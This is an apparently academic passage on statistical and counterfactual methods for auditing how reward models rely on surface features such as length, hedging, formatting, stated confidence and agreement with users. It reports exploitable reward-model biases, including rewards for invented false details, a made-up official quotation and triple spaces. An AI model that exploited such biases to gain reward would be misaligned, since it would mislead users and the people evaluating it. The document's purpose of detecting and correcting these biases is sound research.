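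To compare the sizes of coefficients across models, an analyst can divide each model's coefficients by the standard deviation of its scores within prompts. The standard deviation of all scores pooled across prompts would include the arbitrary constants that differ between prompts. Alternatively, the analyst can multiply each model's scores by the constant that makes the Bradley-Terry formula best predict a common set of human choices. A one-point difference then means the same thing for every model, at least on those comparisons. Comparing a model before and after a bias correction also requires rescaling, because the correction can change the scale of the scores.

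### How precise a coefficient is

The uncertainty in a reliance coefficient comes from which prompts and responses happened to enter the audit set. The basic formula for standard errors assumes that the residuals vary equally at all feature values, which is unlikely for a reward that is only approximately linear. *Robust standard errors* drop this assumption. They are the square roots of the diagonal entries of

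$$\frac{1}{n}\,\hat G^{-1}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i^2\,\Phi_i\Phi_i^\top\right)\hat G^{-1},$$

where $\hat G$ is the estimated Gram matrix and $e_i$ is the residual of response $i$. The formula allows residuals to be larger for some kinds of response than for others, but it still treats the responses as independent.

Responses to the same prompt are usually not independent. An audit set with 64 responses to each of 512 prompts has 32,768 responses. If the products of feature and residual have a correlation of 0.1 within a prompt, the variance of the coefficient is $1 + 63 \times 0.1 = 7.3$ times what the formula for independent responses gives. The set is then about as informative as 4,500 independent responses. Subtracting each prompt's averages does not fully solve this, because the effect of length may differ from prompt to prompt.

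*Clustered* standard errors allow for this dependence by summing the products $\Phi_i e_i$ within each prompt before squaring. Resampling also allows for it, with less algebra. The analyst draws 512 prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the responses to each, and repeats the calculation, including any standardization. After perhaps 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the coefficients give an approximate 95% confidence interval.

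The right unit to resample depends on the intended conclusion. Resampling prompts shows how much the coefficient might change with new prompts, but not with responses from another language model. Eshuijs and colleagues resampled the 11 language models that had written the responses, to allow for similarity among responses from the same model. This is sensible, although intervals based on only 11 clusters are often too narrow. The interval around −124.5 in the sycophancy analysis may be a poor guide to a language model outside the eight studied, because the regression estimates one difference for all eight, while endorsing responses were shorter on average in only six of them.

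None of these methods corrects measurement error. In the running example, a larger audit set would narrow the interval around −0.11 rather than around −0.2.

### Testing many features

An analyst who tests 17 irrelevant features at the usual 5% level has a 58% chance of finding at least one significant result, if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.3% for each feature. It keeps the chance of any false positive below 5% even when the features are correlated, but makes small real effects harder to detect.

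Lamparth and colleagues describe an audit by another group that used this correction. The group tested 17 attributes on one of the Skywork reward models, using rewrites that kept the length the same. Ten attributes raised the reward even though a language-model judge disfavored them, including triple spaces between words and a made-up quotation attributed to a named official. With a corrected threshold of 1%, it is very unlikely that all ten were false positives.

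The correction must count every feature the analyst tried, including those left out of the final report. A similar problem arises when analysts get ideas for features by reading high- and low-scoring responses, because the ideas can appear to hold when tested on those same responses. Analysts can avoid this by choosing features on some prompts and estimating the coefficients on others. In a large audit set, a coefficient can be statistically significant but too small to matter, so it helps to check its size as well.

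### A standardized regression in practice

Eshuijs and colleagues used a regression to find out what their reward had favored during reinforcement learning. They trained 11 language models in three simulated settings: a therapy chatbot, advice about risky actions, and political questions. The reward came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompted to predict a simulated user's satisfaction, rather than from a reward model trained on comparisons.

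The researchers collected the rewards of 15,636 responses to users who wanted encouragement or agreement, and regressed them on nine text features and a harm score. Another language model assigned the harm score, which was high for responses that encouraged a harmful habit or echoed the user's politics. The reward's standard deviation was 0.84 in the advice setting and 2.73 for political questions, so the researchers standardized every variable within each setting. A standardized coefficient of 0.2 therefore means 0.17 reward points for advice and 0.55 for political questions.

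| Variance in reward explained | Harm score alone | With text features |
|---|---|---|
| Advice about actions | 29% | 48% |
| Therapy chatbot | 5% | 24% |
| Political questions | 65% | 70% |

In the advice and therapy settings, caution markers had the largest coefficient in magnitude of any text feature, and it was negative. This is unsurprising for simulated users who want encouragement, and it is weak evidence of how ordinary reward models score hedging.

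Measurement error may also have exaggerated the penalty. Cautious responses are probably less harmful on average, so if the harm score is noisy, part of the reward for harmful encouragement will appear as an extra penalty for caution. Three of the researchers rated 150 responses, and the language model's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with their ratings, about the same as the correlation between one researcher's ratings and the others'. The harm score is therefore reasonably reliable but still contains some error. It was also lower than the human ratings for advice (2.5 against 3.3 on a five-point scale), although a constant gap would not affect the coefficients.

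Responses in the therapy setting had lower harm scores to begin with, and Eshuijs and colleagues note that this could explain the low figure of 5% even if the reward favored harm just as strongly there. They limit their conclusions to the responses their models produced. The feature set included both a count of question marks and the rate of questions starting with words like "what" or "how". Only the rate was significant for advice and only the count for therapy, but this difference could easily come from the overlap between the two features.

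### Similar numbers with other meanings

Some coefficients in this literature measure something other than reliance on a surface feature. For example, *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) estimates how much human ratings improve when a developer gently optimizes for a score. The gain is approximately $A\sqrt{d} + Bd$, where $d$ is the KL divergence from the original distribution of responses.

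The first coefficient follows from a short calculation. Multiplying the weight of each response by $e^{tr}$, where $r$ is its score, raises the average human rating $J$ by about $t\,\mathrm{cov}(J, r)$ and makes $d$ about $t^2\,\mathrm{var}(r)/2$. Eliminating $t$ gives

$$A = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{\mathrm{cov}(J, r)}{\mathrm{sd}(r)}.$$

Apart from the factor $\sqrt{2}$, $A$ is the slope from regressing human ratings on the standardized score. A reliance coefficient comes from a regression with the score as the outcome, so $A$ cannot show which text features the score rewards. The second coefficient, $B$, corrects for curvature as optimization gets stronger.

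Choi and colleagues' treatment of uncertainty is also useful for reliance coefficients. Their 7,050 test results on translation data came from 50 random splits of each of 141 combinations of raters and texts, so they resampled the 141 combinations rather than the 7,050 results. They compare errors only within a dataset because the human ratings use different scales. They also state that a forecast applies only to the ratings, score, texts and range of optimization they checked. That range ends at $d = 0.10$, while choosing the better of two responses typically gives a $d$ of up to 0.19. A comparable statement for a reliance coefficient would name the reward model, the feature set, the scoring method and the audit distribution.

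Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, combine several features into one number, which they call spurious energy. They study language models trained with direct preference optimization and assume that they know which features should not affect the preference. If $\theta_s$ contains the weights the model has learned for those features and $\Delta\phi_s$ is the difference in the features between two responses, the energy is

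$$E\left[(\theta_s^\top \Delta\phi_s)^2\right].$$

With the weights 0.6 and −0.2 and two responses drawn independently from the running example, the energy is $2(0.36 + 0.04 - 0.12) = 0.56$. This is twice the variance of 0.28 that length and hedging explained, because the difference between two independent responses has twice the variance of one. The energy reflects how much the features vary and overlap, but it does not show which feature is responsible or whether the model favors or penalizes it. It also quadruples if all the weights double.

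For neural networks, whose weights do not correspond to named features, Moya and colleagues use pairs of responses that differ only in the unwanted features. In one experiment, they removed every emoji from a response and compared the model's implicit reward before and after. The measure is the average squared difference, which keeps positive and negative effects from canceling. In the earlier example where hedging gained a point in wrong answers and lost one in right answers, the coefficient was zero, but the average squared difference would be 1. The measure depends on rewrites that change only the unwanted feature, and it is hard to change a response's length without changing anything else.

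## When a coefficient is the effect of changing the feature

A coefficient of 0.6 for length describes how scores vary with length across different responses. Developers often want to know instead how much a single response's score would change if it became longer but otherwise stayed the same. The coefficient gives this effect only if several conditions hold. An analyst can also try to measure the effect directly by editing responses and rescoring them.

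### Confounding inside the text

A drug study can give misleading results if the patients who take the drug are sicker than those who don't and nobody recorded how sick they were. Reward models are simpler in one respect, because the score depends only on the prompt and the response. A skilled writer may produce answers that are both longer and more accurate, but the writer's skill affects the score only through the text. Any hidden common cause must therefore act through a property of the text that the feature set leaves out.

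Suppose a reward model rewards only detail, at one point per standard deviation, and detail has a correlation of 0.7 with length. A regression of reward on standardized length alone then gives length a coefficient of 0.7, by the formula for omitted features. This coefficient doesn't match the effect of either of two ways to lengthen an answer. Padding the answer until it is one standard deviation longer would leave the reward unchanged, while adding one standard deviation of detail would raise the reward by one point.

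Adding detail to the feature set removes detail's effect from the length coefficient only if detail is measured accurately. If the measure of detail has a reliability of 0.6, the length coefficient is still about 0.40.

### Conditions for a causal reading

A reliance coefficient equals the effect of changing a feature if:

- the feature set includes every property of the text that affects the reward and is correlated with the feature;
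- the feature varies among responses whose other features are the same;
- the regression has the right shape, including any curves and interactions;
- changing the feature does not change any of the other features in the set.

Lamparth and colleagues discuss similar conditions for the true reward, the quality that the reward model is supposed to track. In their causal reading, a feature is spurious if it has no direct effect on the true reward and can influence it only through other features in the set. They do not assume that an analyst can identify these features from preference data, because comparisons only partly determine the true reward. The reward model's score is easier to study because an analyst can compute it for any text.

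They also distinguish a reliance coefficient from a *controlled direct effect*, which is the change in reward from setting one feature to a new value while holding the others fixed. Many corrections for reward-model bias subtract something like the coefficient. In the example with detail, subtracting 0.7 points per standard deviation of length would penalize padding, which previously had no effect on the reward.

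### Variation in one feature with the others fixed

Lamparth and colleagues call their version of the second condition *feature realizability*. It requires that, for almost every response in the audit distribution and for each feature, another possible response to the same prompt differs in that feature and matches on all the others. If no such response exists, the prompt and the other features already determine the feature's value, and their definition would classify the feature as spurious whatever the reward was.

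Their example has two features, length and the number of exclamation marks. It is usually easy to find a longer or shorter response with the same number of marks. But the number of marks cannot exceed the length, and a very short response may have no alternative with the same length and a different number of marks. The two-character answer "No", for instance, has no room for an exclamation mark unless it loses a letter. Counts of bullet points and headers have the same problem. The condition holds approximately for features that describe the whole response, such as sycophancy or confidence.

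For a regression, such responses have to be in the audit set, not just possible. In the politeness data described earlier, only polite responses contained exclamation marks, so the data can't show how an exclamation mark would affect the score of a response that is not polite. A regression with both features estimates the effect among the polite responses and assumes it is the same for the rest.

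The regression's functional form matters most where it has to fill such gaps, but it can also matter when the data have no gaps, as in the earlier example of a reward that peaked at 300 tokens.

### Controls that change with the feature

Adding features to a regression does not always bring a coefficient closer to the effect of an edit. Suppose a reward model gives 0.4 points per 100 tokens and nothing for worked examples themselves. Adding a 150-token example then raises the score by 0.6 points. In a regression that also includes length, the coefficient of examples is zero because length is held fixed, so an example must replace other text, as with the hedge words earlier. A developer who wants to know how the score changes when a language model starts adding examples needs the 0.6-point effect.

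Human ratings can cause a worse problem. An analyst may add them to the feature set as a measure of quality, to deal with the most important omitted variable. But people may rate a response lower because it hedges. Let quality $Q$ and hedging $H$ be uncorrelated, let the reward be $r = Q$, and let the human rating be $T = Q - 0.5H$. Then

$$r = T + 0.5H,$$

and the regression gives hedging a coefficient of +0.5, although adding a hedge would not change the score. Without the rating, the coefficient would have been zero, which is correct. Among responses with the same rating, those that hedge more must have higher quality to make up for it, and the regression credits this quality to hedging.

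### Editing responses and scoring them again

Because the reward model will score any text, an analyst can skip the regression and compare two versions of the same response. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the effect of a yes-or-no attribute as

$$E[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))],$$

where $X$ is the prompt, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are versions of a response with and without the attribute that are otherwise identical. This is the *average treatment effect*. Taking the average only over responses that already have the attribute gives the effect of removing it (with the sign reversed), and taking it only over the others gives the effect of adding it. The two can differ considerably, so it matters whether a developer wants to know about shortening long answers or lengthening short ones.

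The naive alternative is the average reward of responses with the attribute minus the average reward of those without it. This equals the attribute's coefficient in a pooled regression of reward on the attribute alone, with an intercept.

Ideal pairs of responses do not exist, so Reber and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each response, changing only the attribute. GPT-4o often changed other things too, and in particular it corrected typos whichever attribute it was supposed to change. Comparing an original that has typos with a rewrite that has none therefore measures the combined effect of the attribute and the corrections.

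### Why a second rewrite helps

The solution in *RATE* is to rewrite the response a second time, back to the original value of the attribute, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. For a response $y$ that has the attribute, the estimate is

$$R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)),$$

where $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ is a rewrite of $y$ with the attribute set to $w$. For a response without the attribute, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. Both texts in the comparison have now been through GPT-4o, so neither has typos.

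Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews, with "starts with a vowel" as the attribute. A reward model should not care about this, so the true effect should be close to zero. They then put typos into the reviews that started with a vowel and left the others alone. Two of their reviews, with typos in 30% of the words of the first, show what happens:

| | Original | Rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect of a vowel, one rewrite | Effect of a vowel, two rewrites |
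|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

With one rewrite, starting with a vowel appears to lower the first review's score by 2 points, but the entire difference comes from the typos. Over the whole dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the researchers added typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

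The proof that the method is unbiased uses two assumptions. The side effects of a rewrite must come from the same distribution in both directions. For example, GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it adds the attribute as when it removes it. The reward must also be the sum of a part that depends on the side effects and a part that depends on the attribute and everything the rewriter leaves alone. The average contribution of the side effects is then the same for both rewrites and cancels in the subtraction. Reber and colleagues present these assumptions as sufficient and do not claim that they always hold.

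The cancellation is incomplete if the rewriter makes only some of its corrections each time. Suppose a response has 20 typos, each typo lowers the reward by 0.1 points, and each rewrite removes 80% of the remaining typos. On average, the first rewrite has 4 typos and the second has 0.8. The estimate from a single rewrite is then off by 1.6 points, and the estimate from a double rewrite is off by 0.32. If the reward is not a sum of separate parts, the estimate may also apply only to polished text. An attribute could matter less in a response full of typos than in the clean versions the method compares.

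### Results on length

In another test, Reber and colleagues replaced the reward model with a classifier that judges whether a film review is positive. Length should have little effect on such a classifier. They selected reviews so that the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100%, while the share of negative reviews that were long fell from 50% to 0%. The naive estimate of length's effect rose sharply. The single-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero but drifted downward, and the double-rewrite estimate did not change.

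They then applied the method to several leading reward models. The naive comparison gave much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than the double rewrite, and a smaller effect of sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the apparent length bias of reward models may come mainly from naive evaluation. One of the models had been designed to remove several of another model's biases, including length bias. The double-rewrite estimates suggest that the improvement was smaller than it first appeared.

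The paper prints eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations written by Reddit users. They give an idea of how much the second rewrite matters. The reward model ArmoRM scored these answers between about 0.08 and 0.14. With one rewrite, the longer version scored higher all eight times, by an average of 0.019. With two rewrites, it scored higher only five times, and the average difference was 0.002. Eight answers are too few to estimate the effect of length, but the difference between the two methods is large.

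Part of this difference probably arises because rewriting loses information. When GPT-4o shortens a long answer, it has to leave something out. When it then lengthens the short version without the original, it has to fill the space with something else. Neither rewrite has the lost details, so comparing them is closer to a test of padding than of length in general. For the reward model that rewards only detail, a result near zero would be correct for padding, but long answers would still score higher whenever they contained more detail.

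### What "the same answer, but longer" means

A writer can lengthen an answer by repeating its points, adding background, giving more examples or using more words in each sentence. A reward model may score each of these edits differently, so "the effect of length" has no single value until someone specifies the edit. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that this ambiguity is unavoidable, but point out that their instruction to the rewriter, GPT-4o, at least states the edit in plain language. Their instruction for length was only to make the answer longer or shorter and change nothing else, which left most of the choice of edit to GPT-4o.

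The same question arises for the wordy mathematics solutions that Fein and colleagues used. Rewriting them back to their original length and rescoring them would show how much of the drop in accuracy came from rewriting alone.

A second rewrite does not remove side effects that go in only one direction. In one sentiment example, a list of what a criminal justice degree enables graduates to do became, in the negative version, a list of what it does not. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the text positive again. Both methods therefore find a large effect of positive sentiment, about 0.07. However, the negative version also makes a different and probably false claim about the degree, and the reward model may have scored it lower for that reason.

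Other attributes make no sense for some responses. When GPT-4o was asked to make a neutral question about folding clothes negative, it asked whether the user wanted them "annoyingly the same size". A low score for such a sentence could be due to its oddness as much as its sentiment. Reber and colleagues checked rewrites by reading them and used only datasets where the attribute was consistently well-defined. They note that rewrite quality has no ground truth, so this check depends on the judgment of whoever reads the rewrites.

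### Appending a confidence score

Some features allow a cleaner edit. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a line to the end of each response stating the writer's confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. The number was random, from 7 to 10 in one copy of the response and from 0 to 3 in the other. Both copies had the extra line and no rewriter was involved, so they differed only in the number.

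One experiment used the response pairs in RewardBench and placed an instruction before the prompt that asked for a confidence score. When two copies of the same response differed only in that score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, whether the response was the better or the worse one in its pair. When the better response got the low score and the worse response got the high one, the models chose the worse response much more often than they did without the scores.

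The instruction told the reward model that confidence was important, which could have caused some of this preference. Leng and colleagues repeated the test without the instruction. The preference for high confidence remained but was weaker, and its strength varied between reward models. The effect of a stated confidence number therefore depends on the prompt, as expected if the two interact.

This design also produces unnatural text. In one example, a fluent explanation of how to clean a car, written without any doubts, ends with "Confidence: 2". The reward model may penalize the contradiction between the explanation and the number, in addition to any penalty for low confidence. The test also covers only numerical confidence statements at the end of a response. The hedging phrase that Fein and colleagues put in front of answers may have a different effect.

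Leng and colleagues also trained their reward models further on pairs that favored high confidence for better responses and low confidence for worse ones. The retrained models preferred the low-confidence copy of a worse response. A Llama model optimized against one of them was 2.73 percentage points more accurate on school mathematics problems than one trained with the original reward model, and its calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 6.44 points lower. Training with the same confidence instructions but the original reward model gave worse calibration, so the instructions alone do not explain the improvement.

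### Searching for biases automatically

All the tests so far start from a feature someone already suspects. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) instead had language models propose the features in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, which contains the 17-attribute audit of a Skywork reward model mentioned earlier.

The search began with 20 topics, such as questions about made-up events or requests for help with a conspiracy theory. Several language models answered prompts on each topic, and the reward model scored the answers. Another language model then compared scored answers to the same prompt and suggested attributes more common among the high-scoring ones. To test each attribute, the researchers used a rewriter to add it to existing answers, then measured the average change in reward and how often a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred the rewrite. They kept the attributes with the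 best combination of a large reward increase and a low preference rate from the judge, had a language model suggest variations, and repeated the process.

The discovery that the reward model likes triple spaces between words came out of this process in four steps:

| Attribute | Average change in reward | Judge prefers the rewrite (ties count as half) |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
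| Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The search reached this attribute because one sampled answer happened to contain a typo. None of the sampled answers had triple spaces, so a regression on them could not have produced a coefficient for that feature. Wang and colleagues considered measuring bias by comparing naturally occurring answers with and without an attribute, but rejected this partly because many attributes are too rare. Rewriting solves this problem by creating answers that have the rare attribute.

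The same search found the made-up quotation from a named official, which led the researchers to test invented details more generally. Adding specific false details to answers about made-up events raised the reward by an average of 2.52 points (margin of error 0.51), but the judge preferred the false version only 15.6% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 2.52-point gap means a predicted 93% chance that people would prefer the answer with the false details.

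An effect on one topic may not carry over to another. The same reward model strongly favored lists in answers to requests for how-to guides, but not in answers to a broad mixture of 512 prompts.

Some of the objections that led Reber and colleagues to rewrite twice also apply to the audit. To save money, Wang and colleagues compared each rewrite with the original answer, reasoning that most originals lacked the attribute. This was only partly true for some attributes. For example, 33% of the original answers on conspiracy theories already affirmed that vigilance was responsible. The rewriter had little to add to those answers, so the measured effect was probably too small.

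They did tell the rewriters not to correct mistakes in the original and to keep the length about the same. The second instruction is hard to follow when the original is very short. In one pair, the original was the five-word refusal "I can't help with that", and a rewriter added a suggestion to see a mental health professional, which brought it to 18 words. The reward model might score the longer version higher because it offers some help.

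In the final test, three rewriters from different companies made the edits, and an attribute counted as a bias only if the edits from at least two of them had a significant effect. This protects against one rewriter's habits, but all three could share a habit, such as tidying the text. For triple spaces, a simple program could make the edit without changing any words.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) filters its explanations of reward-model preferences more strictly. It keeps a proposed bias only if edits in both directions support it and the reward model disagrees with the human choice on that pair of responses. The edits provide evidence that the effect exists, and the human choice helps show whether it is a fault.

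### Causal assumptions when training a reward model

Counterfactual rewrites can also serve as training data. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, divide the properties of an answer $A$ to a question $Q$ into causal attributes $C(A)$, such as factuality and relevance, and spurious attributes $SP(A)$, such as length and formatting. They assume that the true reward $R^*$ depends only on the question and the causal attributes, so that

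$$R^* \perp SP(A) \mid Q, C(A).$$

One assumption is that, once the question and the causal attributes are known, length and formatting carry no further information about quality. Another is *stability*, which means that the relationship between the causal attributes and the true reward would stay the same if other people labeled the data or another model wrote the answers, though the correlations with length and formatting might change.

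Their method does not need a list of the spurious attributes. A language model identifies the causal attributes and rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of them, and the reward model is trained to prefer the better version. But a clearer answer may also be longer, so these pairs could lead the reward model to favor length. The researchers therefore also pair the same answers with an unrelated question and label them as tied. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so length should not decide between them.

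This assumes that a reward model that ignores length when comparing two irrelevant answers will also ignore it when comparing two relevant ones. Lamparth and colleagues describe a related method that always labels an answer written for another question as worse than one written for the question asked. Its guarantee also depends on the assumed causal structure and on the labeling rule being correct.

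The stability assumption is doubtful where people disagree about what makes an answer good. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated the same responses using the same criteria. Their agreement was low (intraclass correlations between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the researchers used interviews to trace the differences to incompatible clinical approaches. Lamparth and colleagues also cite an analysis of which principles explain human choices in different datasets. A preference for neutrality over information matched 58.0% of the relevant choices in one dataset and 40.8% in another. If labelers differ this much, replacing them could change how much factuality or relevance counts, which would violate the stability assumption.

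Srivastava and colleagues report that their training raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, and accuracy on its safety questions by up to 13.2%. These gains are good evidence that the extra training pairs help, but weaker evidence for the causal assumptions, because a reward model can become more accurate while its scores still depend partly on length. Testing for that dependence would require editing the length of answers and comparing the scores before and after training.

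## When relying on a surface feature is a fault

If a reward model's scores rise by 0.4 points per 100 tokens, this coefficient alone doesn't show whether there is a problem, because longer answers may deserve higher scores. To call it a bias, an analyst needs a standard for how much the reward should vary with length on the same responses.

### What makes a feature spurious

Lamparth and colleagues start from the true reward, the quality that the scores should track. They call a feature *spurious* if average quality does not depend on it once the prompt and the other features are fixed. For a feature $\phi_i$, a prompt $x$ and a true reward $R$, this amounts to

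$$E[R \mid x, \phi_1, \dots, \phi_K] = E[R \mid x, (\phi_j)_{j \neq i}]$$

for almost every response in the audit distribution. Someone who already knows the prompt and the other features learns nothing more about average quality from $\phi_i$. A feature that fails this condition is *structurally relevant*.

The same feature can be spurious in one feature set and relevant in another. Suppose completeness alone determines quality, and longer answers tend to be more complete. In a set without completeness, length is relevant because it helps predict quality. Adding completeness to the set makes length spurious.

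A spurious feature can also have a nonzero coefficient when an analyst regresses true quality on the features. Suppose quality is highest for answers of medium length, and these answers also contain the most headings. Among answers of equal length, headings make no difference to quality, so they are spurious. But a linear term for length can't fit the peak in quality, and the number of headings partly can, so headings get a positive coefficient.

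### Completeness, honest hedging and requested brevity

Length often reflects quality only in part. One answer may be longer because it includes a step that other answers omit, and another because it repeats itself. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that length may count as relevant under their definition in such cases. Separating the useful part of a feature from the rest would require stronger assumptions or further evidence, such as experiments or correct labels. However, their classification of what a correction can do assumes that the corrected feature is spurious. That assumption will often be false for length unless the feature set also measures what makes long answers better.

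Hedging is a harder case because its value depends on the question. A hedge makes a wrong answer less misleading when a language model can't answer the question correctly, but it makes a right answer to an easy question less useful. Hedging therefore affects quality, but the two effects can cancel, as in the earlier example, so that the true reward has a hedging coefficient of zero. A reward model that ignored hedging would also have a coefficient of zero, but it would score hedged answers too low on hard questions and too high on easy ones.

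Some penalties for hedging are too large. Fein and colleagues found that adding an expression of uncertainty to the correct answer made five reward models much less likely to score it above an incorrect one. An unnecessary hedge may deserve a slightly lower score, but a hedged correct answer is still better than a wrong one.

When a user asks for a short answer, length matters to quality. The definition requires length to be irrelevant to quality for almost every prompt, so if even 5% of the prompts ask for brevity, length counts as relevant for the whole audit distribution. An analyst can examine these prompts separately, or add a feature that measures how far each response is from the requested length.

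### Three possible standards

The simplest standard is a coefficient of zero, which is the aim of many length corrections. It is appropriate if true quality has no linear relationship with the feature after adjusting for the other features. This is a strong assumption when those are all surface features. In the example where completeness alone determines quality, a reward model that measured quality perfectly would fail this standard because its coefficient for length would still be positive.

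Another standard is how much people rely on the feature when they judge the same pairs of responses. This treats people's choices as the right target, so the comparison can show that training exaggerated a tendency in the data but will miss any fault that people share.

Stiennon and colleagues had annotators improve summaries by hand. When the edit shortened the summary, people preferred the edited version 7.7 percentage points less often than they did overall. For the larger reward model, the drop was 20.2 points. Only the extra 12.5 points are a fault if the model should match people, but the whole drop is a fault if length should have no effect. In that case, people have the same fault to a lesser degree.

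A third standard can be a measured form of quality, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. This can expose faults that people share, but it gives no value to anything left unmeasured. If clear explanations are longer and correctness is the only measure, a reward model that credits clarity will appear to give too much credit for length.

### Computing excess reliance

*Excess reliance* is the reward model's coefficient minus the coefficient for the standard, computed with the same features on the same responses. If $s$ is the score that the standard assigns, the excess for feature $i$ is

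$$g_i(r) - g_i(s) = g_i(r - s).$$

The two sides are equal because the regression formula is linear in the outcome. Excess reliance is therefore the coefficient from regressing the reward model's error, $r - s$, on the features.

A correction can also remove only the excess, meaning the amount by which a feature's coefficient exceeds the standard's value. Lamparth and colleagues prove that subtracting a feature multiplied by its coefficient from the reward makes that coefficient zero and leaves the others unchanged. By the same algebra, subtracting the feature multiplied by its excess brings its coefficient to the standard's value. This guarantee holds only on the audit distribution.

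The subtraction makes sense only if both coefficients have the same units. Human judgments are usually choices between two responses. The analyst therefore rescales the reward model's scores to fit those choices, as when comparing reward models, and then converts the rescaled scores into choice probabilities.

Both outcomes also need the same kind of regression. Suppose a reward model adds 0.4 points per 100 tokens, and other properties of the two responses, unrelated to length, add a normally distributed difference with a standard deviation of 2 points. Suppose also that people choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, so there is no excess. A linear regression of the score differences on the length differences gives 0.4. A *logistic regression* of the choices, which models the log-odds of a choice as a weighted sum of the feature differences, gives about 0.25. This coefficient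 is smaller because leaving out the other properties makes each choice less predictable. Subtracting 0.25 from 0.4 would give a false excess of 0.15.

The remedy is to convert the reward model's scores into predicted choice probabilities, then run the same regression on these probabilities and on the human choices. With linear regressions, both coefficients are in percentage points. For pairs with one right and one wrong answer, the analyst can use correctness in the same way, by asking how the features predict which answer is right. Some invented numbers show how much the standard matters:

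| Change in probability (percentage points) | 100 extra tokens | One extra hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model prefers the response | +9 | −8 |
| People prefer the response | +6 | −6 |
| The response is the correct one | +2 | −10 |
| Excess over zero | +9 | −8 |
| Excess over people | +3 | −2 |
| Excess over correctness | +7 | +2 |

The reward model gives too much credit for length by every standard. It penalizes hedging slightly more than people do. Correctness alone would justify an even larger penalty, because hedges are more common in wrong answers in this example. But a larger penalty could still be a mistake, because a hedge can be a sign of an error without causing it, and a language model could learn to drop the hedge and keep the error.

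### What people's choices reward

The human standard requires a regression of people's choices on features of the responses. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran an early one on 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful response. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The regression was

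$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i}},$$

where $\phi_i$ is 1 if A has more of the feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal. The researchers also used a prior that pulls the weights $\alpha_i$ toward zero, much as ridge regression does.

With the other features equal, no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, although people also favored truthful responses. Together the features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, close to the roughly 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model. However, the features included conciseness but not word count, so differences in length could have affected the other weights.

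Agreement with the user is not always a fault, since the user may be right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues therefore graded how much each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (a public site where users vote between two models' answers), and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

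Part of this preference was for warranted agreement. For valid factual claims, the difference was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was +3.4 in HH-RLHF, +23.4 in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. These are raw differences rather than length-adjusted coefficients, but they show that one overall coefficient for agreement is a poor standard, because a reward model could match people's average preference for agreement and still reward agreement with the wrong claims.

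Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, let the data suggest the features. For each of seven datasets, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each input with a few active features, on the differences between numerical representations of the paired responses. A language model then described the features in words. The researchers entered one feature $z_j$ at a time in a logistic regression that also included the difference in word count, $\ell_\Delta$:

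$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell_\Delta),$$

where $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability. They excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. The table gives some of the resulting changes in the predicted probability of being chosen.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
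| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM (contentious topics) | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

Chatbot Arena's operators use a related regression, called style control, to adjust their ranking of language models for length and Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text). The +19 shows that formatting predicts votes even among answers of similar length. But the coefficient may also reflect better organization or other properties that accompany formatting, because each regression contains only one feature besides length. Movva and colleagues describe their results as correlations, not causal effects.

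The results also show no single human standard. Reddit users favored definitive answers, while PRISM's annotators disliked definitive opinions on contentious topics. Annotators also disagree within a dataset. In Community Alignment, annotators on average strongly preferred bullet points to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

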